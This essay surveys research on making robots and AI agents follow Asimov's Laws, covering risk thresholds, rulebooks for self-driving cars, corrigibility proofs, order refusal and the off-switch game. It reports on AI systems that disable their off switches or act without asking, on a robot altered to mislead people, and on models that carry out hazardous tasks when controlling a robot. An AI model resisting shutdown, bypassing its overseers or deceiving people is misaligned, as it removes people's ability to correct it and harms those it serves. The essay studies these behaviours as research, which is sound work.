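The detective in *The Naked Sun* says the First Law covers only what a robot knowingly does. If he is right, the Law depends on the robot's own estimate of the risk, however wrong that estimate is.

A risk threshold wouldn't stop the two robots in that novel that unknowingly serve poisoned milk. Most things that people add to milk are harmless, so the robot that adds the chemical might put the chance of hurting anyone at 0.001. The robot that serves the milk might make the same estimate, since most milk is safe. Both estimates are below 0.005, although the milk is certain to poison whoever drinks it. A threshold low enough to stop these robots would also stop robots from serving ordinary milk. It would be better if the robots told each other what they had done.

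Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006), in *Asimovian Multiagents*, applied the first two Laws to teams of people and software agents. Such teams had failed in unexpected ways, and the researchers wanted the Laws to guarantee a minimum standard of behaviour. They noted that Asimov had written the Laws for one robot dealing with one person, and that "harm" needed a concrete meaning in each system. They applied the Laws in two domains and gave them a different concrete meaning in each, which suggests that a definition suited to one job may not transfer to another.

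They were mainly concerned that neither people nor agents have perfect information. They concluded that an agent has to detect when it is uncertain and resolve the uncertainty while still following the Laws. The soup robot could do this by taking the soup's temperature or asking the resident whether her hands are steady today.

Checking takes time, so the robot also needs a way to decide when to check. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to carry out real tasks safely, works through an example. If the agent acts at once, it has a 0.1 chance of causing harm and losing 1.5 points. If it checks first, it avoids the harm but always loses 0.3 points. Acting at once loses only 0.15 points on average, so an agent that maximises its average score never checks.

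The paper compares this with the preference of a user who dislikes bad surprises. For that user, acting at once is as bad as a certain loss of:

loss = (1/κ) × ln(1 − p + p × e^(κΔ))

Here p is the probability of harm, Δ is its severity, and κ is how strongly the user dislikes risk. When κ is 2, the loss is about 0.53, well above the 0.3 lost by checking, so checking is worthwhile. The exponential makes a rare large loss count for more than a guaranteed small loss with the same average.

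When harm is certain, the formula gives the same result as the average. *TAP* points out that harm is certain in standard safety training, because the requests are themselves harmful, so this training gives an agent no reason to treat risks differently from averages. The method seems a good fit for the First Law, but somebody still has to choose κ. At κ = 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.21 and the agent goes back to acting without checking.

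### Costs and constraints in automated cars

Gerdes and Thornton, who are engineers at Stanford, used the Laws as a model for an automated car. Such a car chooses its path by minimising a cost, for example:

cost = C₁ × (squared distances from the ideal path) + C₂ × (changes in steering angle)

A high C₂ makes the steering gentle and lets the car drift a little from its path, while a low one does the opposite. A designer could add collisions to this sum and give them a penalty a million times as large as the one for a jerk of the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this because when some penalties are vastly larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce sudden or extreme movements. They prefer to make avoiding collisions a hard constraint, so that the car steers as sharply as it needs to.

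They considered harm too difficult for a car to calculate. A laser scanner doesn't show how badly a crash would hurt someone, and cars that did know could behave perversely. They cite an example from Noah Goodall of a car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. So they replaced harm with collisions:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
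2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule.
3. It should not hit anything else, unless avoiding it would break either of the others.

These rules keep very little of Asimov's Laws except the ban on injuring people and the idea of a ranking. They don't cover orders, and they don't require the car to put itself in the way of somebody else's accident.

When a car can't satisfy all its constraints, the program replaces each one with a very large penalty for breaking it, with the largest for pedestrians and cyclists, and looks for the path that breaks them least. This avoids the paralysis that a contradiction causes in formal logic.

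Gerdes and Thornton admit that the ranking won't always minimise harm, since a pedestrian's minor injury might matter less to society than extensive property damage. Other vehicles also have people in them, so a worse result is possible: the car might crash head-on into a family's van to avoid brushing a cyclist's elbow. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept some bad results in return for clear rules, because unavoidable collisions should be rare.

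The rules don't remove uncertainty either. The car has to classify a shape at the roadside as a cyclist or a dustbin, and a programmer has to decide how sure the car must be. In effect, this puts the risk threshold in the object-recognition software, where the public is less likely to notice it.

Gerdes and Thornton didn't extend the strict treatment to traffic law, because drivers balance it against other aims. They simulated a car that meets an obstacle in its lane, using the kind of program that already runs on test vehicles. With the lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, blocking the road. With a low penalty for crossing the centre line, it passed on the left. Where crossing was too dangerous, it could use the shoulder.

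### Rulebooks

The self-driving car company nuTonomy needed many more than three rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes its system. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h. A rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone at least slows down as much as possible.

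A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single order, this is strict priority. But designers can also leave some pairs unranked, or give several rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum. No outcome is forbidden outright, because the car must still choose when all its options are terrible.

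Strict priority works better here than it did with the soup, because ties are common. Most routes a car considers involve no predicted collision, so they all score exactly zero on the collision rule and the car can use the lower rules to choose between them. This works only if the planner treats its predictions as facts. Hardly any route has exactly zero chance of a collision, so if the designer scored routes by that chance, the car would decide everything by tiny differences in risk.

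Censi and colleagues tried different rankings on nuTonomy's test platform, a Renault Zoe. In one test, they made the planner register two imaginary vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and needed about 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more gently. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

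Under the second ranking, the car would therefore choose a harder crash over one it was to blame for. The ranking is strict, so the car would do so even if the other crash would only scratch some paint. Asimov's First Law, which doesn't mention fault, would favour the swerve. But Gerdes has since moved towards the idea behind the second ranking. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he argues that drivers already have a social contract, set out in traffic law and court decisions, and that it can settle what a car should do when, say, a bicycle suddenly enters its lane.

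nuTonomy's working code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. They thought that only human safety had an undisputed place, at the top. In their view, engineers should not decide the other important rankings, especially those about liability, without public debate and regulation.

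They also proved that designers can add a rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any earlier preference between outcomes. A rule added anywhere else may reverse some of them. For example, Asimov put the Zeroth Law at the top, which allowed his robots to injure people.

### Learning to put safety first

Many robots now learn their behaviour from rewards, so researchers have tried to build priorities into the learning. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes two approaches. Skalse and colleagues' algorithms provably learn a ranked set of goals under certain assumptions, but they don't guarantee safety during learning, so a robot might scald several people before it learned not to. Nangue Tasse and colleagues try to set the penalty for unsafe outcomes so that the best policy makes those outcomes as unlikely as possible. If that works, the robot behaves as it would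 under strict priority and refuses to bring the soup.

A robot can learn from recordings instead of from its own accidents. In *LexiSafe* (2026), it first learns to be safe, then learns to do the job well within those safety limits. *LexiSafe* proves a bound on how far the result can fall short of the safest behaviour. The bound depends on the size of the model, the amount of data, and how well the data covers the situations the robot will meet. In one step of the proof, the shortfall can be up to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the robot's estimates of harm, where γ is how much each moment counts compared with the one before. If γ is 0.99, the shortfall can be up to 200 times that error. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.0001, the gap between the two soup options, the estimates would have to be accurate to 0.0000005.

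*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for an AI assistant. A corrigible assistant lets people correct it or shut it down. With the highest priority first, the assistant should wait for human approval before it acts, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do its task. The list has no separate ban on harming people.

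Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, but builds it from a weighted sum with gaps between the weights. Suppose the task scores between −1 and 1, and the mildest irreversible side effect scores −0.1. Then weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The assistant can gain at most 2 points on the task, but it loses at least 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 points if it causes an irreversible side effect, so causing one is never worthwhile. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an assistant with suitable weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects.

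These weights are small enough to avoid the instability that Gerdes and Thornton describe. They work because the task's value has a limit and violations have a minimum size. That suits rules about the assistant's own conduct, since it either waits for approval or doesn't. Such weights wouldn't give the First Law strict priority, because a risk of injury can be arbitrarily small. If a designer added injuries to the list with a penalty of 2.1 points, an extra risk of 0.0001 would add only 0.00021 points to the expected penalty, and almost any benefit would outweigh it. A care robot may do well to follow strict rules about its own actions and use weights for their possible consequences.

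The guarantee weakens when the assistant has to learn the goals. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so an error of 0.01 points allows up to an 11% chance of a violation. Larger gaps reduce the constant, but larger weights also magnify errors in the individual goals.

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds is much less useful, because its conditions hold only if γ is below one ninth. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The margin for side effects is always less than the fourth weight, which is always less than a quarter of the sum, so a larger γ can't meet the requirement. An assistant that met it would value the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one. The bound on the chance of a violation also grows at least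 ninefold with each extra round, so it would pass 100% long before the robot had run 1,000 errands. Nayebi gives proofs but no experiments, and leaves the automatic choice of weights for later work.

Under Nayebi's ranking, the soup robot would propose bringing the soup and wait for someone to approve, instead of deciding for itself whether an extra risk of 0.0001 was acceptable. While it waited, the resident might get up to fetch the soup herself.

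## Deciding which orders to obey

An assistant that waits for approval still needs a way to tell whose approval counts. The Second Law gives a burglar the same authority as the manager of a care home, and it doesn't settle what a robot should do when someone's order doesn't match what she wants.

### Five checks before a robot agrees

People turn down orders for many reasons, from inability to moral qualms, but early robots could usually refuse only because they didn't know how to do something or weren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five things a robot should check before it accepts an order:

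1. **Knowledge:** Does it know how to do this?
2. **Ability:** Is it physically able to do this, now or normally?
3. **Priority and timing:** Can it do this right now?
4. **Social role:** Does its relationship with the speaker oblige it to do this?
5. **Permissibility:** Would doing this violate a norm?

They focused on the last two. Their robot recognises two kinds of authority. A supervisor can give it ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give orders on a reserved list. In a care home, a resident might order tea, but only the manager could order the robot to unlock the medicine cabinet. A stranger has neither role, so the robot doesn't have to obey him.

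The robot has a single principle of permissibility, which is that it may decline anything that could possibly harm an agent, including itself. It adopts a goal only if someone with the right role wants it and the principle doesn't permit the robot to decline.

In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a table. It sits down and stands up when a person tells it to. When he tells it to walk forward, it replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." He repeats the order, and it objects that walking is unsafe. He promises to catch it, and the next time he gives the order, it walks.

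The robot reaches its two refusals differently. The first time, it has no reason to expect danger, so it accepts the goal and starts its walking routine, which checks the sonar sensors, finds no surface ahead and stops. The robot now has a record of the edge, so the second time it infers that walking could harm it and never adopts the goal. The promise is an exception to the rule about edges, so the robot is no longer permitted to decline.

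As IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out, this reverses the order of Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot disobeys a person to protect itself. That seems sensible when the person giving the order may not have noticed the edge. But the robot accepts the promise without checking it, so a prankster could make the promise and then step back. The word "possibly" also sets no risk threshold, so a care robot would need an exception for hot soup.

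### Asking when the order is doubtful

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, added a third response to accepting and refusing, which is to ask. His program estimates how likely it is that an order is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and counts an order from an unauthorised person as unsafe. It then picks the response with the lowest expected cost:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
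|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an order is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for carrying it out, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. It would carry out the order only if the chance that it was clear exceeded 18/19, or about 95%. An operator who worries more about unsafe orders can raise the loss assigned to carrying one out, here 20, without retraining anything.

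Derner tested the program on three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. None of the six versions carried out any of the 142 unsafe orders, even when a scripted person insisted. However, when Derner asked the same models to execute, ask or refuse without the program, they carried out only one unsafe order in 852 decisions. The program's main advantage was therefore probably in handling ambiguous and impossible orders. But it carried out fewer of the clear household orders, 72% compared with 92%, so its users would have to answer more questions.

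These models read descriptions of scenes and didn't move anything. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but went ahead with the task in every trial with a real robot.

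The models sometimes misidentified an object. In other cases they identified it but didn't predict what would happen. In the 174 real runs where a model complied with the burner order, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cited these dangers in text. Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task, and one task was stabbing a doll, which the First Law wouldn't forbid. Still, a permissibility check can't prevent an explosion if the robot never considers that the can might explode.

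The Second Law also doesn't cover what a robot should do when nobody has given it an order. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a robot controlled by language commands should hold still by default when it has no order or can't carry out the one it has. Developers need to test whether each trained model does this, because a model trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements may move anyway.

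### When people disagree

A single ranking of the residents is too crude to decide which orders a robot should obey, though it could settle an argument over a window. A visitor may be entitled to ask for tea but not to interrupt the medicine round to get it. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) separates three kinds of authority for robots that send each other requests: the authority to make a request, to carry it out, and to override what the receiving robot is already doing. Permission to ask never obliges the other robot to comply. A robot that may direct a second robot also can't necessarily direct a third one through it.

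*COMMET* (2025) instead predicts what the user would want. When someone else gives the home robot a command during a task, the program gives a language model five examples involving the user and prompts it to choose a response that fits the user's preferences. This could work well for a robot with one owner, but in a care home it would favour whichever resident the robot was serving at the time.

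The robot can also get people to talk to each other. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests robots' social skills. In one scenario, someone asks for scissors, but another person picks up the only pair first. The robot should mention that the first person asked for them. In conflicts of interest, it should name the people affected and propose a compromise, an order in which to act, or a refusal. It fails if it simply carries out one side's request. This approach would suit the argument about the window, but there would be no time for it while Ada and Ben were choking.

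A robot controlled by a language model has to apply whatever ranking of orders its designer chooses, which can be difficult. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a system whose operator has installed Asimov's Laws and whose user wants all the fire alarms silenced at night. Training models to reason about who gave each instruction and which takes precedence improved their results on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, extended earlier findings that models often ignore the official ranking but strongly obey social cues such as authority or consensus. A robot might therefore obey a burglar who sounds authoritative over a manager who doesn't.

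### What someone says and what she wants

Even when only one person is giving orders, a robot has to decide whether to follow an order or do what it thinks she wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this choice mathematically. The person and the robot share the goal of doing what is best for her, but only she knows what that is. Each possible action has features, such as how hot the soup is or how soon it arrives, and she gives each feature a weight. The robot knows the features but has to infer the weights from her orders.

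She sometimes orders the wrong thing, though costly mistakes are rarer than trivial ones:

probability of ordering *a* ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large, her orders are nearly random.

In an invented example, Ada orders a drink every afternoon. The right drink is worth 1 point and the wrong one is worth 0. She prefers tea, but one day in five she says "coffee" by mistake, which corresponds to a β of about 0.72. A robot that always obeys her scores 0.8 points a day on average.

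A second robot knows how often she misspeaks but not which drink she prefers. Each order for tea multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by 4, and each order for coffee divides them by 4. After eight orders for tea and two for coffee, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If she then says "coffee", the odds fall only to 1,024 to 1, so the robot brings tea. It soon scores nearly 1 point a day.

Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model is right, a robot that makes the best use of past orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The first robot follows every order only if the person always orders the best action. The more erratic the person's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

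Now suppose Ada never misspeaks. She wants tea when she is alone and coffee when her daughter visits, which is one day in five. The robot's model has no feature for visitors, and her orders follow the same pattern as before, so the robot again treats "coffee" as a mistake and brings tea every day.

| Why Ada says "coffee" | Obedient robot | Inferring robot, after learning |
|---|---|---|
| She misspoke | 0.8 points a day | Nearly 1 |
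| Her daughter is visiting | 1 | 0.8 |

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out features that people cared about obeyed less than it should, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

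They also suggest a check in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and tests whether any set of weights could make each order the best choice. If many orders fail this test, the robot keeps obeying, since its model is probably wrong. For example, a model in which people want soup either as hot or as cold as possible can't explain an order for warm soup. Without the check, a robot with that model would never serve warm soup. But the check wouldn't help Ada, because a preference for coffee explains each coffee order. The robot would do better to ask her whether she meant coffee.

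Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### Why a robot might accept being switched off

A robot might protect itself even without the Third Law. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of the obedience study, thinks that almost any goal would have this effect, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The Second Law might not prevent a robot from avoiding shutdown. It requires the robot to obey an order to shut down, but it doesn't forbid the robot to lock the door so that nobody can come in and give that order.

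Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how uncertainty could give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action, but doesn't know how good or bad it would be for a person. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, which gives her the action's value, U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. This is worth U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

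*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Russell in which a robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to have any value from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that the booking is good and Alice approves it, and a good booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because Alice rejects bad bookings.

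Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to decide without her if she might make a mistake.

A robot should sometimes bypass a person. The researchers imagine an automated car driving a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch. Nor should a robot be as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would be too unsure to choose useful actions.

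### Why it might not ask

Neth changes the example so that Rob is fairly confident. The booking's value now lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might not say what she wants. If the chance of a misleading answer is ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With the original hotel, the same calculation gives a limit of about 31%.

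Whether Rob asks therefore depends heavily on its initial beliefs about Alice. Neth objects that this defeats the purpose of the game, which was to make robots defer without designers having to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. Specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard. The original result also assumes that asking has no downside. If a question annoys Alice by more than half a point, the confident Rob won't ask even when her answers are perfectly reliable.

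A robot may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

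| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

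In this case the assistant could tell her which code it has. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make an assistant defer less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged. If the robot can learn about people's wishes from other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide what to do.

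Recent work has kept uncertainty but added other requirements. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the wish to shut the robot down strict priority over everything else. It assumes that this wish is simple enough for people to express without error, so the robot has no reason to second-guess it. That assumption is plausible for a nurse, but the priority would also let the toddler stop the car on a motorway, so a designer would have to add a rule about who may use the switch.

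### Russell's three principles

Russell proposed three principles to replace the Laws in a talk announced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017). Under these principles, a robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour.

| | Asimov's Laws | Russell's principles |
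|---|---|---|
| Harm | The robot must not cause or allow it, whatever the person prefers. | It matters as far as people prefer to avoid it. |
| Orders | The robot must obey unless someone would come to harm. | An order is evidence of what a person wants. |
| The robot's survival | The robot must protect itself unless a higher Law requires otherwise. | It matters only if it helps people get what they want. |

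UC San Diego's *A Human Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes Russell's example of a car that a passenger has told to drive to the airport. A car with that fixed goal would resist being turned off, because it then couldn't reach the airport. A car built on Russell's principles would let the passenger turn it off, because that choice is evidence about what the passenger wants.

These principles would improve on the Laws in some of Asimov's stories. The technicians in "Little Lost Robot" chose to work in weak radiation, and a robot that learned from their choices would leave them alone. But the principles contain no separate ban on injuring people. If a burglar wants a homeowner's jewellery and she wants to keep it, the robot has to weigh their preferences against each other. The off-switch game doesn't show how to do this because it has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell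 and colleagues leave adding a second to future work. Nautilus notes that Russell acknowledges difficulties with his approach.

Learning preferences also doesn't establish who is entitled to give orders. A care home would probably do best to combine the approaches. The robot could use people's roles to decide whose orders count, infer what those people mean, and ask when their meaning is unclear. Any member of staff could switch it off without having to convince it.

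## Testing and verifying a robot that follows the Laws

Unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, a robot that rescues people has to predict what they are about to do and what would happen if it stepped in. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that could do this in a very simple setting. It used a *consequence engine*, an internal simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the people and things around the robot.

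### Simulate, score, act

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and a robot nearby has four possible moves. The engine simulates each move and scores the danger to the person and to the robot. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in. |
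| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in. |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole. |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in. |

If all the robot's moves are equally safe for the person, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person, so here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. Winfield and colleagues thought this matched the First Law remarkably well, because the robot normally avoids hitting people but will do so to prevent something worse. The Law doesn't specify that a bump is better than a fall, so the designers decided that when they chose the numbers 4 and 10.

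They tried the idea on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine, and another, called H, stood in for a human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and H couldn't detect it. But H swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

A's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about 30 possible moves. It projected H's path as a straight line at constant speed, which wasn't quite accurate. However, A reran the simulation with updated positions every half second, and the errors shrank as A got closer to H.

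A avoided the hole every time when it was alone. When H was heading for the hole, A intercepted it every time and then went back to its own task. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved at least one about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, and it saved neither in 14 runs.

In one of those 14, A detected the danger to both robots, tried to rescue them at once, and missed its chance to rescue either. It then turned round and continued to its own destination. Winfield's (2014) blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* described a failure like this as "really great dithering (or bad, if you're an H-robot)".

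The cause was a set of potentials much like the ones that drive Asimov's Speedy round the selenium pool. Winfield and colleagues had used them in place of the danger table to score 30 moves quickly. A's destination pulled it, and anyone in danger pulled it harder. When H and H2 pulled equally, A had no reason to prefer either. It succeeded as often as it did only because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes noticed one danger before the other. With more precise equipment, it would presumably have succeeded less often.

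Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason to leave the dilemma visible in an experiment, but it does not justify leaving Ada and Ben choking.

### All three Laws in humanoid robots

Robot A could not take orders, so it covered at most the First and Third Laws. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, added the Second. They used two NAOs, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall, and one again stood in for a person. The arena held two small tables, and the researchers told the other robot that one of the tables was dangerous. The "person" could walk to a table or say "Go to location A" or "Go to location B".

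About once a second, the robot worked out from the person's gaze which table she was heading for. It then simulated going to either table or to one of three points along her path. Both machines stopped automatically when they came within half a metre of each other, so the robot could block her by standing in her way.

The robot treated a plan as safe for the person if it left her more than about 36 centimetres from the danger. It scored unsafe plans on her safety alone. It scored safe plans on its own safety and on whether they carried out her order, always giving the order more weight. Similar safety thresholds would let a robot bring someone hot soup.

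| What the person did | Her order | What the robot did | Ranking shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood still | None | It started with the dangerous table as its goal, but went to the safe one. | Third Law alone |
| Stood still | Go to the dangerous table | It went there. | Second over Third |
| Walked towards the dangerous table | None | It blocked her, although this took it closer to the danger than she was. | First over Third |
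| Walked towards the dangerous table | Go to the safe table | It blocked her, then went where she had told it to go. | First over Second |

The robot therefore followed Asimov's ranking in all four situations, running the same code each time. But the situations were easy. Nobody gave conflicting orders, only one person was ever in danger, and "harm" meant standing too near a table.

The robot also could not tell whether the person knew about the danger. If the technicians in "Little Lost Robot" had approached that table on purpose, it would have blocked them too, and they would have been just as annoyed.

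### One changed line

In a companion study, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), the two NAOs played a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup. The arena had two buttons, one that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty, and only the robot had the information about which was which. The robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either one. It predicted that the person would trust it and go wherever it pointed.

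For each option, the robot predicted how well the person would do (q_h) and how well it would do itself (q_e). One line of code turned these predictions into a score, and Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of it:

| Score | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| q_h | When the person headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise it left her alone. |
| q_e | It went to the right button itself, whatever she did. |
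| −q_h | When she headed for the right button, it pointed her to the wrong one. If she was already going wrong, it did nothing. |

The last robot gained nothing by its behaviour except the person's loss.

In one sense this result is just arithmetic, because any program that looks for the highest score will look for the lowest if someone inserts a minus sign. In a robot vacuum cleaner, that change would only result in poor cleaning. It is more worrying in a robot that helps people, because the robot needs to predict where a person is going, what she wants and whether she will take its advice, and those predictions are equally useful for cheating her.

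Vanderelst and Winfield's robots keep their rules in a separate module, whereas Asimov's robots have theirs built into their positronic brains. Because the module is separate, engineers can inspect it on its own, but they can also easily replace it.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server, which would disable it if someone had changed them. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker and concluded that only regulation and legislation could. They also warned that without such legislation, work on ethical robots would increase the risk of misuse. The experiments don't establish that, since someone who wants an aggressive robot can program one without starting from an ethical one. But an honest programmer could type the minus sign by mistake, and a manufacturer would want to catch that before the robot reached a care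 home.

### Searching every case

A test shows only what a robot did in the staged situations. *Model checking* automatically searches every state a program can reach to prove that a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the checker produces a sequence of events that breaks it.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to the consequence engine. A real arena has infinitely many positions, so they modelled it in software as a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one turn. Each of two people had a 50% chance per turn of stepping towards the hole.

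The checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It couldn't prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because a person could fall when the hole lay between them and the robot and the robot couldn't get past. So the researchers tried a narrower property: if the robot knows that someone is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person doesn't fall. The checker proved this for both people.

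They then calculated that the first person never fell, while the second fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to a far corner, close to its destination, because nobody was in danger yet. By the time the second person was in danger, the hole was in the robot's way. The robot still satisfied the property that the checker had proved, even though one of the two people usually fell. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that their engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move will leave the robot with only bad options.

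They also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four results: the person falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the person is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. The checker confirmed that the engine chose an action that dropped the person in the hole only when every other action would do the same, and that it sacrificed the robot only when every alternative was at least as bad by the engine's ranking.

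However, this wasn't the program that had run on the e-pucks. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the researchers had to convert the robot's numerical scores into logical comparisons of how bad an outcome was and who suffered it. The conversion might have removed a mistake in the original scores, and then the checker could not have found it.

### Proving that a program keeps the Laws

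Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* by writing the NAO's decision program in a form that software could translate automatically for the checker. This program is the governor described in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They tested it with the Laws "not because they represent a viable code of machine ethics" but because the Laws are well known and simple.

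They also added a planner that proposes three places to intercept the person only if all the robot's existing tasks would let her get too close to the danger. They put two tie-breakers below the Third Law. When the person is still far from danger, the robot chooses a plan that gets it into position early, in case its timing is off. When she is close, it chooses a short walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

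The checker tested three properties, one for each Law. Suppose the robot chooses task X when it could have chosen task Y.

- **First Law:** Y would not have kept the person safer.
- **Second Law:** If Y would have followed her order better, Y would have put her in more danger.
- **Third Law:** If Y would have been safer for the robot, Y would have put the person in more danger or followed her order less well.

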